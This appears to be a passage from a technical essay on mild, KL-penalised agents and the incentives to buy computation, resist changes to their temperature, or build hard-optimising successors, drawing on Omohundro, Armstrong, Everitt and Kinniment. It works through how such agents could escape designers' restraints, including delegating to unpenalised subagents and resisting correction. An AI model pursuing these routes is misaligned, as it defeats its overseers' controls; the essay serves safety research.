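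Nats are a good guide in this situation. Taking ten times as many draws always adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Each nat is worth at most 0.1 to an agent that has reached β = 10, so the tenfold increase is worth at most 0.23.

If good options are very rare, a large cut in the price of computation may change nothing. In the example with two plans, one more draw has a 0.01 chance of finding the rare plan, which adds 1 to the score, so searching is worthwhile only if a draw costs less than 0.01. Above that price the agent takes whatever it draws first, and below it the agent searches until it finds the rare plan. It does nothing in between because there are only two scores and every draw has the same price. When the agent searches, its score minus search costs averages 0.5 at a price of 0.005 and 0.995 at 0.00005. If the rare plan had a base probability of one in a million, the threshold would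 be 0.000001, and an agent that cut its price from 0.005 to 0.00005 would still take the first plan it drew.

The price of a draw also has a lower limit. The physical minimum, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit at room temperature, is so far below what processors use today that it hardly constrains anyone. The parts of a draw that processors don't perform matter more, and may include running a chemical test or waiting for a customer to reply. If those parts account for 0.001 of the 0.005 price per draw, free processors cut the price only to 0.001. The agent's q then falls only to about 0.045, and the agent gains about 0.055 per decision instead of 0.10.

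An agent with few decisions left may not recover the cost of its processors. In the example, the processors cost 5 and bring in 1.8 over 20 decisions. An agent with a 2% chance of being switched off after each decision can expect to make 50 decisions, which bring in 4.5, so it shouldn't buy them. If the chance is 1%, it can expect to make 100 decisions, which bring in 9, so it should buy them.

Good habits are a substitute for computation. If experience raises the rare plan's base probability from 0.01 to 0.1, the net value at β = 5 rises from 0.18 to 0.55. Making thinking free would then add 0.45 to the agent's net value, instead of the 0.82 it would have added before. An agent that meets the same kind of decision every day may do better to learn the answer than to buy more computing power to work it out each time.

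Deciding whether to buy processors also takes thought. Ortega and colleagues reject this kind of weighing as a general account of limited agents, but they accept that it can describe how an agent allocates resources beforehand, which includes buying processors. The agent makes that choice once, and a rough calculation is enough when the purchase is worth many times its price.

All these figures assume the score is accurate. If the agent also allowed for an error budget, a limit on how wrong the score may be on average, its q would stop falling at some point even with unlimited draws.

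### Better search, higher stakes and more decisions

Blind sampling is about the least efficient way to search, so a better method can be worth as much as cheaper hardware, and can make the agent a much harder optimiser without any new processors. Suppose the agent can halve the options at each step, as in the sorted library catalogue, and that each step costs c. Reaching the top fraction q then takes log₂(1/q) steps instead of 1/q draws. If c is 0.005, the best q is about 0.014 and the net value is 0.96. Blind sampling would match that only if each draw cost about a seventh as much.

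Higher stakes have a similar effect. If every score is a hundred times as large and the price per draw stays at 0.005, the agent's best q falls from 0.10 to 0.01, just as it would if draws became a hundred times cheaper. The investment in processors now brings in 0.9 per decision instead of 0.09, so it repays its cost of 5 after six decisions. An answer that the agent can reuse a hundred times raises the stakes in the same way, because the agent searches once and collects the score a hundred times.

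The number of decisions determines how much the agent should spend. Suppose that spending I units of score on processors brings the price per draw to 0.005/I. The agent then falls short of a perfect score by 0.1/√I on each decision. Over N decisions, the total loss including the processors is

I + 0.1·N/√I

This is smallest when I = (0.05·N)^(2/3). An agent with a thousand decisions ahead should spend about 14 and choose from the top 2.7%. With a million decisions ahead, it should spend about 1,400 and choose from the top 0.27%. So an agent with a thousand times as many decisions should spend a hundred times as much, which cuts q to a tenth. On these assumptions, the agent never becomes a maximiser for any finite number of decisions, but as that number grows, it keeps buying more computing power and q approaches zero.

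### How people respond

Economists have studied the same trade-off in people under the name rational inattention, a theory Christopher Sims introduced in 2003. In this theory, people choose what to attend to, and processing information lowers their payoff. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews the results. When each unit of information lowers the payoff by λ, the best behaviour is again the exponential rule, with the person's own average behaviour as the base policy. People respond more closely to their circumstances when the stakes are higher or λ is lower.

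The review gives another reason why a price cut may be worth nothing. If information is expensive enough, or prior beliefs are strong enough, the best plan may be to consider a single action and gather no information. For example, an employer who is almost sure that an applicant is unsuitable doesn't read the application. Because the employer buys no information, the gain from a slightly lower price is zero by the envelope theorem.

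Easier access to information doesn't necessarily make it easier to process. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that people can have access to the whole Internet and still take in very little of it.

Sims assumed that people have a fixed capacity for processing information, while other economists assume that people can expand it at a cost. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, devised a test to distinguish these assumptions. If capacity is fixed, a larger prize for the same task can't make people more accurate, because they would already have examined the task in the best way available to them for a small prize. They applied the test to existing experiments. In one, by Dean and Neligh, participants saw 100 balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 of them were red. A correct answer earned a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of a cash prize, and participants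 were right 67%, 71%, 72% and 75% of the time, respectively.

The increase is statistically significant, so a fixed capacity doesn't fit. The test also rejected a fixed capacity on tasks in which people recognised shapes or counted balls, but found no strong evidence against one when people judged the size of an angle. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people may reach their limit on such a task even for a small prize, or may not find further effort worthwhile. They also report that a machine-learning system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays failed the test when its developers varied the penalties for errors in training.

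However, the size of the increase fits the exponential rule badly. With two equally likely answers, the rule makes the odds of a correct answer equal to exp(prize/λ). The accuracy of 67% at the smallest prize implies odds of about 2 to 1. A prize nineteen times as large should raise them to more than half a million to 1, but accuracy was only 75%, which is odds of 3 to 1. These are averages over many people, some of whom may have ignored the prizes, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. Each further gain in accuracy seems to have taken the participants much more effort than the one before, as it does for an agent with a cost per draw. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) identifies the part of the theory that may be at fault. The usual measure of information, with a constant cost per unit, forces the elasticity of attention to incentives to be the same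 at every level of incentive. The paper proposes a wider class of cost functions that lets it vary.

People can also buy tools that reduce the effort of paying attention, which is the closest parallel to an agent buying processors. *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) derives what such a tool should be worth. Suppose a reminder raises the chance of completing a paid task by 29 percentage points. Then each extra dollar of reward should add about 29 cents to what a person will pay for the reminder. The proof is another envelope argument. The prediction holds even if reminders are a nuisance, because the nuisance lowers what people will pay by the same amount whatever the reward.

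In the largest experiment, 2,306 people could earn a bonus of $3 to $12 by completing an online survey after a delay of two days to six weeks. Reminder emails raised completion by 29 percentage points when the bonus was $3 or $4, and by 16 points when it was $11 or $12. People would pay more for the reminders when the bonus was larger, but only 7 cents more per extra dollar in the low range and 2 cents more in the high range, where the estimate is imprecise. People underrated the effect of reminders by an estimated 84%.

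In another experiment, 1,465 people judged whether a picture contained more correct or more incorrect sums. Cutting the number of sums from 100 to 10 raised accuracy by 19 percentage points, so each extra dollar of prize money should have led people to pay about 19 cents more for the shorter version. They paid 10 cents more at first and only 3 cents more after some practice. The fall was mostly among people who learned from feedback that they had done at least as well on the long version. They seem to have given too much weight to a few times when the shorter version hadn't helped.

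Bronchetti and colleagues conclude that people may be uncertain or mistaken about the cost of their own attention, and that experience doesn't necessarily correct them. A program can count its draws and record its scores, so it could estimate the value of a cheaper draw more easily than a person can estimate the value of a reminder. Still, the experiments show that an agent may buy too little cheaper thinking even when it would gain a good deal from it, because it decides based on what it believes its costs are, not on the real costs.

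A lower price of computation never hurts an agent on its own, because the agent can keep its old choice and receive the old score. This can fail if others also get better at thinking. Chen, Luo and Pei (2015) analyse people who want to coordinate with one another and divide their attention between public and private signals. When everyone's capacity for attention grows, people may give less attention to the more accurate signal or ignore it altogether, and welfare can fall. Welfare can even be higher with limited capacity than with unlimited capacity.

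Competition can also divide the gains unevenly. *Investor sophistication and capital income inequality* (Kacperczyk, Nosal and Stevens, 2019) models financial markets in which better information technology widens the gap in income from capital, and less sophisticated investors move from risky securities into safer ones.

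## Would the agent want to lower its own temperature?

In the example with two plans, a move from β = 2 to β = 10 raises the agent's free energy by 0.51. The agent will accept a loss of up to that much to lower its temperature only if it judges the change by the free energy it would have afterwards. Whether it judges the change this way depends on what the KL term stands for.

Suppose two drivers go equally slowly on an empty road, one to save petrol and the other to enjoy the view. The first would buy a more efficient engine and then drive faster, while the second would keep driving slowly. Similarly, the KL term may be a cost to the agent, like an electricity bill, or part of its goal, because it wants to stay close to the base policy Q. The agent has a reason to reduce the term if it is a cost, but no reason to remove it if it expresses what the agent wants.

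### Judging a new temperature

An agent whose goal includes the penalty charges every nat at its present rate, 1/β, even when it is considering how it would choose at another temperature. Let P be its present choice probabilities under the exponential rule, F its present free energy, and P′ the probabilities it would have after the change. It values the change at

E′[U] − (1/β) · KL(P′‖Q) = F − (1/β) · KL(P′‖P)

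where E′[U] is the expected score under P′. The two sides are equal because the exponential rule makes ln P(x) equal to ln Q(x) + βU(x) − ln Z, and F equals (1/β)·ln Z. KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is largest when P′ is the same as P. By this agent's own standard, any change in its choices is a loss, whether it makes the agent harder or softer.

An agent that pays for its thinking values the change at the free energy it would have at the new, lower price. The interrupted agent, which pursues only the score and has to stop thinking when its time runs out, looks only at the expected score. For agents that all start at β = 2, the values are:

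| β after the change | Agent that pays for thinking | Agent that runs out of time | Agent that wants to stay near Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (no change) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.60 | −0.45 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 1.00 | −1.28 |
| infinite | 1 | 1 | −1.30 |

The agent that is penalised for thinking would sacrifice up to 0.51 per decision to move to β = 10, and the agent that runs out of time would sacrifice up to 0.93. The agent that wants to stay near Q would sacrifice up to 1.31 to prevent the move.

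The agent that wants to stay near Q may still want faster processors, because it has to search for its choice. The rejection sampler needs seven draws on average at β = 2. If each draw lowers the agent's utility by 0.001, removing that loss would save it 0.007 per decision, but it would still take the rare plan 7% of the time. It can't gain more than it already loses to the search, whereas the agent that chooses softly to save computation gains mostly by choosing differently.

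### The same choices from different motives

The three agents choose identically until someone offers a change of temperature. The value they place on facing the decision, their certainty-equivalent, doesn't necessarily identify the temperature either. Ortega and colleagues prove that problems with different temperatures and suitably adjusted scores can produce the same choices and the same certainty-equivalent. For example, an agent at β = 10 whose two plans score 0.025 and 0.225 takes the rare plan 7% of the time and values the decision at 0.03, as does the agent at β = 2 with scores of 0 and 1.

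The formula also fits a motive unrelated to thinking. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2018) proves that maximising the free energy is equivalent to playing against an imaginary opponent. The agent chooses its probabilities, then the opponent subtracts an amount from each option's score and incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with that amount. The opponent does best by making the agent indifferent among its options. In the example with two plans, it subtracts exactly 1 more from the rare plan's score than from the ordinary plan's, which cancels the rare plan's advantage. An agent that chooses softly because it expects such an opponent doesn't become safer by buying processors, since β now describes how heavily the opponent is penalised for doing harm.

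A designer who can read the agent's program can check whether the quantity it uses to compare futures penalises divergence at the present temperature, at the future one, or not at all. The designer then doesn't need to guess the agent's motive from its choices.

### Resources for almost any goal

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that advanced AI systems of almost any design will try to improve themselves and acquire resources. Changes to the system itself last, so it benefits from them for the rest of its future. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives because they will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract them. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), an essay on his website Self-Aware Systems, he applies the argument to a robot that plays chess. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors,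 so it forms a subgoal of getting more of both.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known form of the argument in 2014 and called it the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that some things raise the chance of achieving many different goals in many different situations, so many different intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes cognitive enhancement, resource acquisition, self-preservation, better technology and keeping one's goals.

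The general argument applies directly to an agent that chooses softly because thinking is costly. More computing power gives it a higher score or a lower thinking cost, whatever the score measures. The argument doesn't apply in the same way to an agent that wants to stay near Q, because choosing less softly would work against its goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists similar exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to use few resources or to be unintelligent.

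Designers can't always create such an exception by adding a dislike of self-improvement. Omohundro argues in *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009) that a system would treat a built-in aversion to changing itself as a problem to solve, for example by building another agent to do the work. This is right if the aversion is an obstacle to some other goal, but a system that wants what the aversion protects has no reason to work around it.

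Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow with his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the money less than the time it would take to get it. A machine that wants only to deliver milk as soon as possible would be wrong to stop on the way to improve its mind.

Gallow then tests the thesis on an imaginary agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, with no bias towards any outcome. In a single decision, this agent is equally likely to prefer either of two acts, even if one brings in resources. Over several decisions, it tends to favour acts that leave it more choices later. It also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can keep its present desires and choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Each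 of the three possible outcomes is equally likely to be the one it likes best. It changes its desires only if changing them and getting *a* is the best of the three, so it keeps them two times out of three.

Gallow finds no bias towards cognitive enhancement, but he does find a mild bias towards acts that leave less to chance. He suggests that enhancement may leave more to chance, because the agent can't predict what it will choose once it is cleverer. In the example with two plans, that is true only of moderate enhancement. The agent's choice is harder to predict at β = 5 than at β = 2, but almost certain at β = 10.

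These results describe an agent whose desires are entirely unknown. For the soft agent, we know the score, the cost of thinking and something about how many decisions lie ahead, so we can calculate whether more computing power is worth its price. Gallow's distinction between having something and pursuing it still matters, since an agent with few decisions left shouldn't buy processors that it would accept for free. Gallow also notes that having more options isn't always an advantage, because a longer list takes longer to consider. This applies less well to computing power, which reduces that time.

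*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts, such as raising the probability of success, support his conclusion. An agent with a numerical score avoids most of this difficulty, because a purchase either raises its expected score after costs or doesn't. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that an AI system may want some power without wanting it enough to destroy its rivals, much as a state may seek power but also care a little about people elsewhere. How strongly an agent wants more computing power depends on how quickly the returns diminish. In the model with evenly spread scores, a single hundredfold cut in the cost of a draw gives nearly all the possible gain.

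### Which agents keep their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, ask which agents would change themselves if they could. In their model each action has two parts, something the agent does in the world and a choice of the policy (its rule for acting) or the utility function that it will have at the next step. They assume that the agent can make any change at any time. They then compare agents that differ in how they value the future:

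- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts its future actions as if it would keep its present policy.
- A realistic agent scores the future with its present utility function and predicts that the changed policy will do the acting.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. The hedonistic agent sets the function to 1 for every outcome, which gives it the highest possible total, and stops caring about chess. The ignorant agent expects that modifying itself won't affect what it does later, so it is indifferent to doing so and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees that its altered self would play worse chess, so it leaves its utility function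 alone.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by its original utility function. Suppose that at some step the agent is about to adopt a policy that would do worse by that standard after some possible observation. Taking the same action in the world while keeping its old policy would have a higher expected value, so an optimal agent would not make the change. Hibbard had earlier shown only that one of the optimal policies leaves itself unmodified, whereas this result covers all of them, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

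The theorem assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do, and that its utility function and its beliefs about the world depend only on its actions and observations in the world, not on the modifications themselves. The guarantee covers only situations the agent actually reaches, so a new policy might act badly in others.

Harmless changes are still possible. Everitt and colleagues mention one that speeds up computation while leaving behaviour essentially the same. Their example is the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code only when it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial.

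The theorem doesn't show that an agent would preserve softness that isn't in its utility function. Everitt and colleagues give a close parallel, in which designers make an agent occasionally act at random so that it learns more about its world. This usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. The same reasoning applies to an agent that takes the ordinary plan 93% of the time because thinking uses computation. Its goal doesn't favour the ordinary plan, and it would achieve that goal better if it could find the rare plan with less computation.

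The theorem doesn't show that an agent with the KL penalty in its goal will keep the penalty, because the penalty isn't a utility function of the required kind. A utility function scores what happens, so the expected utility of a random choice between two plans can't exceed that of the better plan. The KL penalty depends on the probabilities with which the agent chose, and a self-modification changes those probabilities. The formula for judging a new temperature does give the agent a reason to keep the penalty, because it shows directly that every other set of choice probabilities is worse by the agent's present goal. This result also holds for a series of decisions, since an agent can replace the series with a single choice of a complete plan, as Ortega and Lee note.

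How the agent values its future matters as much here as in the chess example. Suppose the penalty is part of the goal and someone offers the agent a move from β = 2 to β = 10. Its free energy is 0.03 if it stays. A hedonistic agent accepts, because its free energy after the move would be 0.54 by its new standard. An ignorant agent expects no change in its behaviour and is indifferent. A realistic agent refuses, because the move is worth −1.28 by its current standard. So if a designer puts the penalty into the goal but lets the agent value its future at whatever temperature it will then have, the agent will lower its temperature to zero.

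Everitt and colleagues warn that if the designers get a realistic agent's utility function wrong, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It will also resist corrections to its temperature. If the designers set β to 10 and later want to reduce it to 2, the agent expects the change to lower its value from 0.54 to 0.06 per decision.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality by itself doesn't make an agent keep its goals, because an agent that has given up a goal isn't failing to take the means to any goal it still has. One reply in the LessWrong discussion of the paper is that designers will probably build AI systems that judge future states by their present values, as the realistic agent does and as people roughly do. This reply depends on a prediction about design, not on the nature of rationality, so the paper's objection still weakens the case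 that an agent will keep a penalty it values. It doesn't weaken the case that the agent will buy processors, because the purchase serves a goal that the agent has both before and after buying.

### Reasoning about the cost of reasoning

Ortega and colleagues hold that no agent can fully weigh its own costs of deliberation. Suppose that finding the plan with the highest score is too hard, so the agent instead looks for the plan with the highest score minus the cost of evaluating it. This is another maximisation problem with its own costs, and subtracting those creates a third. The regress never ends, and each new problem is typically harder than the one before it. Ortega and Lee therefore don't allow the agent in their model to reason about its costs at all.

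The objection is sound against an agent that tries to find the ideal amount of thinking for every decision. Deciding whether to buy a processor is much easier, because buying one is an ordinary action with a price and an effect on later scores. In the model with evenly spread scores, an agent with a thousand decisions ahead gains 90 from processors that cost 5, so it would still buy them if it estimated the gain at a tenth of its true size. It could learn how the scores are spread from a hundred draws at 0.005 each, or 0.5 in total.

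Errors in the agent's estimates are more likely to change its decision when the gain is close to the price, but a wrong decision then loses less. With 60 decisions ahead the gain is 5.4, so an agent that wrongly declines to buy loses 0.4. Getting the answer right is worth no more than that, and deciding how long to think about it is worth even less. The regress is endless in principle, but less is at stake at each level, so a sensible agent can stop early. This fits the exception that Ortega and colleagues make for allocating resources beforehand.

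Forbidding the agent to think about costs wouldn't remove the incentive either. The interrupted agent subtracts nothing for its thinking, and it gains more from a move to β = 10 than the agent that subtracts a cost. It only needs to notice that it scores better when it gets more done before it has to stop. An agent with no idea how its hardware affects its later choices would miss the opportunity. Omohundro expects such ignorance to be temporary, because he argues that systems with goals will be driven to model their own operation.

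### When buying processors is out of character

An agent that chooses softly stays near its base policy, and buying processors may be something the base policy almost never does. A penalty on unusual actions would then apply to the purchase itself. Let p be the probability of buying under the base policy, and G the amount that the purchase adds to the agent's total, after its price. The exponential rule gives odds of p·exp(βG) to 1 − p in favour of buying, so the agent buys more often than not when

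G > (1/β) · ln((1 − p)/p)

Suppose an agent at β = 2 can buy processors for 5 that would take it to β = 10. It pays for its thinking, so it gains 0.51 on each later decision. The table shows the charge on the right-hand side of the formula and the number of later decisions that the agent needs to have ahead of it:

| Probability of buying under the base policy | Charge | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
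| 1 in 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 15 |
| 1 in a million | 6.9 | 24 |
| 1 in a trillion | 13.8 | 37 |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 115 | 237 |

The penalty on the purchase offers little protection because it applies only once, while the agent gains from the purchase in every later decision. The penalty also grows only with the logarithm of the purchase's rarity, and splitting the purchase into smaller steps leaves the total unchanged.

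Rarity is a much better protection if the agent can only find the purchase by drawing plans at random. At 0.005 per draw, finding a plan with a probability of one in a million costs 5,000 on average, and the agent needs about 9,800 later decisions to recover that. For a probability of one in a trillion, it needs about 10 billion. But few agents are likely to search blindly for something that suppliers advertise, and the purchase isn't rare if the agent learned its habits from companies, which buy computers all the time. A base policy that gives the purchase zero probability rules it out, but the designers would also have to exclude every other route to more computation.

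For an agent that wants to stay near Q, the base probability of buying hardly matters, because lowering its temperature would reduce its net value by 1.31 on every later decision. But it can still gain from higher stakes. Suppose it can buy something that multiplies all its later scores by five. Its temperature stays the same, but it now behaves just like an agent at β = 10 with the original scores, taking the rare plan 99.6% of the time. Its expected score is 4.98 and its penalty is 2.28, so its net value rises from 0.03 to 2.70 per decision. The agent doesn't want to lower its temperature, but it has a good reason to look for higher-stakes decisions. A fixed cap on the divergence of each decision would prevent this, since an agent with such a cap doesn't respond to the stakes.

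## Can a soft agent end up with a hard-optimising successor?

An agent that wants to keep its own temperature may still build another system to act for it, and that system may not share its restraint. The simplest example is a satisficer, which accepts any plan that reaches a threshold. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes one that scores a point for each paperclip it makes and aims for an expected score of 9. It meets that target once it is 90% sure of having made ten, and it doesn't go on to turn the universe into paperclips.

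Suppose this agent can reach its target only by a complicated plan. It could work out the plan itself, or it could turn itself into a maximiser of the same score, which would then do the planning. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected score, so its expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's. (Armstrong allows an exception for worlds in which others punish maximisers.) An agent that can edit its own code may find this change much easier than working out the plan. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are likely to be as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers find a very good way to forbid the change.

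This shows only that a satisficer would accept becoming a maximiser, which is a weaker claim than the one in the title. A satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no reason to change. In a comment on Armstrong's post, however, BruceyB describes a case in which a satisficer does have a reason. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can accept 9 or refuse them and get 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9, because they meet her target, so before the toss she expects 8.5. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 to get 10, so she would expect 9. She can therefore meet her target only by rewriting herself as a maximiser.

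Sally could avoid the rewriting by choosing a whole strategy in advance instead of one move at a time, but in this game she would then act just as a maximiser does. Other readers objected that her satisfaction should be part of the score itself, so that the score stops rising at 9 paperclips and she has no reason to want a tenth or to change herself. Such an agent is already a maximiser, though, and it may go to great lengths to become more certain of its 9 paperclips, like the machine that keeps painting cars. Armstrong and his critic eventually agreed that they differed mainly about what to call a satisficer.

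Armstrong's satisficer has no view about which acceptable plan to prefer. Arbital's *Reflective stability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI safety, uses this to separate two properties. An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of building a successor that thinks as it does. It is reflectively stable if it will build only successors that think as it does in the relevant respect. A satisficer is consistent, because another satisficer would meet its target, but it isn't stable, because a maximiser would meet the target too. An agent that cares only about paperclips is stable in what it values, since it builds only other agents that care about paperclips. (Stability is therefore no virtue in itself.)

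*Mild optimization* adds that a satisficer can lose its mildness without building anything as complex as a new agent. At many points in its reasoning, it can take the highest-ranked solution as easily as a random good one. Even a thermostat forces part of the world towards a particular state, so it is hard to draw a line between ordinary tools and optimisers.

An agent that is penalised for departing from a base policy Q prefers acceptable plans that are more likely under Q. How much this protects against a hard-optimising successor depends on which actions the penalty covers.

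### A charge that falls once

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper on training language models with human feedback, gives the usual form of the penalty in reinforcement learning, which is the KL divergence between the agent's action probabilities and the base policy's, averaged over the situations the agent reaches. Cohen and colleagues define a penalty over the agent's whole lifetime, which for a model that acts one step at a time is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. Both penalties apply only to the agent's own actions. Another system's actions reach the agent as observations, which add nothing to the penalty.

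Suppose the agent with two plans has β = 5 and faces the same choice at every step. After the penalty, its usual mixture is worth 0.18 per step, while always taking the rare plan would be worth only 0.08, so it has a good reason not to become a hard optimiser.

Now give the agent one more option, which is to build a system that takes the rare plan at every step from then on. Suppose the base policy would do this with probability one in a million. Choosing it for certain costs

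(1/5) · ln(1,000,000) = 2.76

After that, the agent only has to leave its successor alone. The base policy would do the same, so the agent incurs no further penalty, and the successor scores 1 at every step. That is 0.82 more per step than the agent would get by choosing for itself. The total gain is 2.46 after three steps and 3.28 after four, so it exceeds the initial penalty from the fourth step.

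An agent that follows the exponential rule over the whole series of steps builds the successor with these probabilities:

| Steps ahead | Total if the agent keeps choosing | Total if it builds the successor | Probability of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | −1.76 | 0.006% |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 18% |
| 4 | 0.72 | 1.24 | 93% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 2.24 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 18.1 | 97.2 | almost 100% |

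Each further step makes the odds of building a successor about 60 times higher. The penalty for a hundred rare plans in a row is 92 if the agent carries them out itself and 2.76 if it builds a successor that does.

As with buying processors, a low base probability delays the change but does not prevent it. Even a successor with a base probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰ is worth building from the 57th step. A softer agent also waits longer, but not by much. At β = 2 it builds the one-in-a-million successor if at least eight steps remain, and at β = 0.5 if at least 28 remain.

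A fixed cap on the divergence at each step, which makes an agent insensitive to the stakes, also fails to stop it from building a hard-optimising successor. With a cap of 2.09 nats per step, the agent can't be certain of building the successor in one step, since that would take 13.8 nats. But it can have about a 19% chance of building it at each step. If it keeps trying, it has an 87% chance of succeeding within ten steps.

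If the base policy learns, a recurring penalty for departing from it can become a one-time penalty, even without a successor. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised imitator, which predicts what trusted people will do next by weighing all the programs that could have produced their past behaviour, giving shorter programs more weight. Some of these programs copy the people faithfully until a certain event happens for the first time, then pursue the agent's score almost perfectly. They have made the same predictions as the faithful programs so far, so their weight is lower only because of the extra code for the switch. If that code takes 20 bits, their weight is lower by a factor of about a million.

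When the event happens, the imitator therefore assigns a probability of about one in a million to the entire near-optimal course of action, however long it is. The agent's total penalty for following that course is about the same as for the successor in the example, and it stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of steps ahead. With a fixed base policy, the agent would be penalised again at every step.

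### Charging for what the successor does

The obvious repair is to penalise the successor's actions too, at the agent's own rate and relative to the same base policy. In the example, a successor that always takes the rare plan would then add only 0.08 per step, less than the 0.18 the agent gets by choosing for itself. The best successor would be one that chooses exactly as the agent does, so the agent would build one only for some other advantage, such as speed. This fits what *Mild optimization* says is needed, which is that building a second system that optimises hard shouldn't count as mild, but building one that optimises mildly might.

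To apply the penalty, the designers need to define a successor, and Armstrong's *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016) explains why this is difficult. Many different goals are easier to reach with a powerful subagent, and a subagent tends to escape restrictions on its maker, such as limits on resources or movement. If the definition is imperfect, the agent can build something that falls just outside it. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong suspects that the problem of definition is unsolvable. That discussion concerns a penalty on the agent's impact on the world rather than on KL divergence, but in both cases the penalty is zero once the subagent exists. The penalty for building a subagent therefore has to be larger than the penalties the agent would incur without one.

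A definition that is too broad also causes problems. If an agent gives a class of students a useful textbook, its action affects everything they go on to do, but penalising the agent for all of those effects would discourage it from helping anyone.

The designers also need a base policy that covers the successor's situation. Suppose the agent writes text and its successor runs a factory. A base policy learned from writing gives no sensible probabilities for furnace settings, and if it gives a setting zero probability, the penalty for choosing that setting is infinite.

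The policy that designers measure divergence from also matters. Suppose they penalise each successor for diverging from its immediate predecessor, and the successors climb from β = 0 to β = 10 in a hundred equal steps. Each step's divergence shrinks with the square of the step size, so all hundred add up to only about 0.05 nats, but the last successor diverges from the original base policy by 4.56 nats. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for keeping a model aligned while it repeatedly improves itself, avoids this by measuring each version's drift from the initial model instead of the previous version.

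The agent can avoid some of these difficulties by copying itself exactly, since an exact copy is as soft as the original. If the softness sits in one line of code, the agent could just as easily make a harder-optimising successor by leaving that line out. But if training has spread the softness over billions of numerical parameters, the agent would have to train a harder-optimising system, and it would face the same problem its designers did in making the new system pursue the right goal.

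### Penalties on thinking

Designers could avoid the need for a base policy by making the agent care about how much computation it uses. Megan Kinniment (2022) examines this idea in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*. An embedded agent's thinking is a physical process in the same world it acts on, so its score can depend on its thinking as well as on the results.

Kinniment's example is a machine that sells tickets bearing random numbers between 0 and 1, and the player can cash in only the best one. This is the same problem as drawing options with evenly spread scores at a price per draw, and it has the same cut-off. But the price here is a penalty that the designers chose and the agent cares about. If the penalty applies to the amount of computation rather than the money spent on it, faster processors don't remove it. Kinniment suggests that the agent might be reflectively stable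 by default in this simple model, since it maximises its expected score including the penalty.

Engineers already train some neural networks this way. In a method devised by Alex Graves, a network outputs the probability that it will go on computing at each stage, and the training penalises the time it takes.

The agent can avoid the penalty by having the computation done elsewhere. One reader of Kinniment's post points out that an agent that wants to think efficiently cares only about its own thinking, so it may build a copy of itself without the penalty. Kinniment accepts that designers probably can't specify the penalty well enough to prevent this. It would have to cover thinking that the agent delegates, but not all the thinking that people do in the future.

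Kinniment's main idea is that even a badly specified penalty may make the agent less likely to escape it. Before the agent has delegated anything, it still incurs the penalty for its own thinking, so it tends to take the first plan that is good enough. If many ordinary plans are good enough, it will probably take one of them before it finds a way to escape. Suppose escape plans score very well but make up only one in a million of the plans the agent might draw. An agent that accepts any plan in the top 10% then chooses an escape plan about once in 100,000 decisions.

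This protection does not last, however. Kinniment notes that if the chance of escape at each step stays the same, the probability that the agent has escaped tends to 1 over time. In the example, it reaches one half after about 69,000 decisions. A partial escape also makes the next one more likely. If the agent finds a way to cut the penalty per draw a hundredfold, it starts to choose from the top 1% and finds another escape plan about once in 10,000 decisions. After another hundredfold cut, it chooses from the top 0.1% and escapes about once in 1,000 decisions. Kinniment warns that such cycles could, at worst, produce sudden, hard-to-predict switches from mild behaviour to maximising.

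These odds apply to an agent that comes across escape plans by chance. An agent that has read about computer science knows that it can run a program on another machine, and can work out what doing so would save. It then faces the same choice as the agent deciding whether to build a successor, and a few steps may be enough to make delegation worthwhile.

A penalty on computation also has side effects that make it hard to set. In practice it would apply to carrying out a plan as well as finding one, so it would favour simple plans whether or not they were better. A penalty high enough to make the agent mild might also make it much less useful. Kinniment describes an agent solving a series of increasingly difficult puzzles. It may switch itself off once it is confident of its answers, which could be welcome, or it may give up at the start because the puzzles aren't worth the computation. Kinniment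 thinks the general direction is promising but doesn't expect a straightforward version to keep an agent mild.

### Imperfect agents that rewrite themselves

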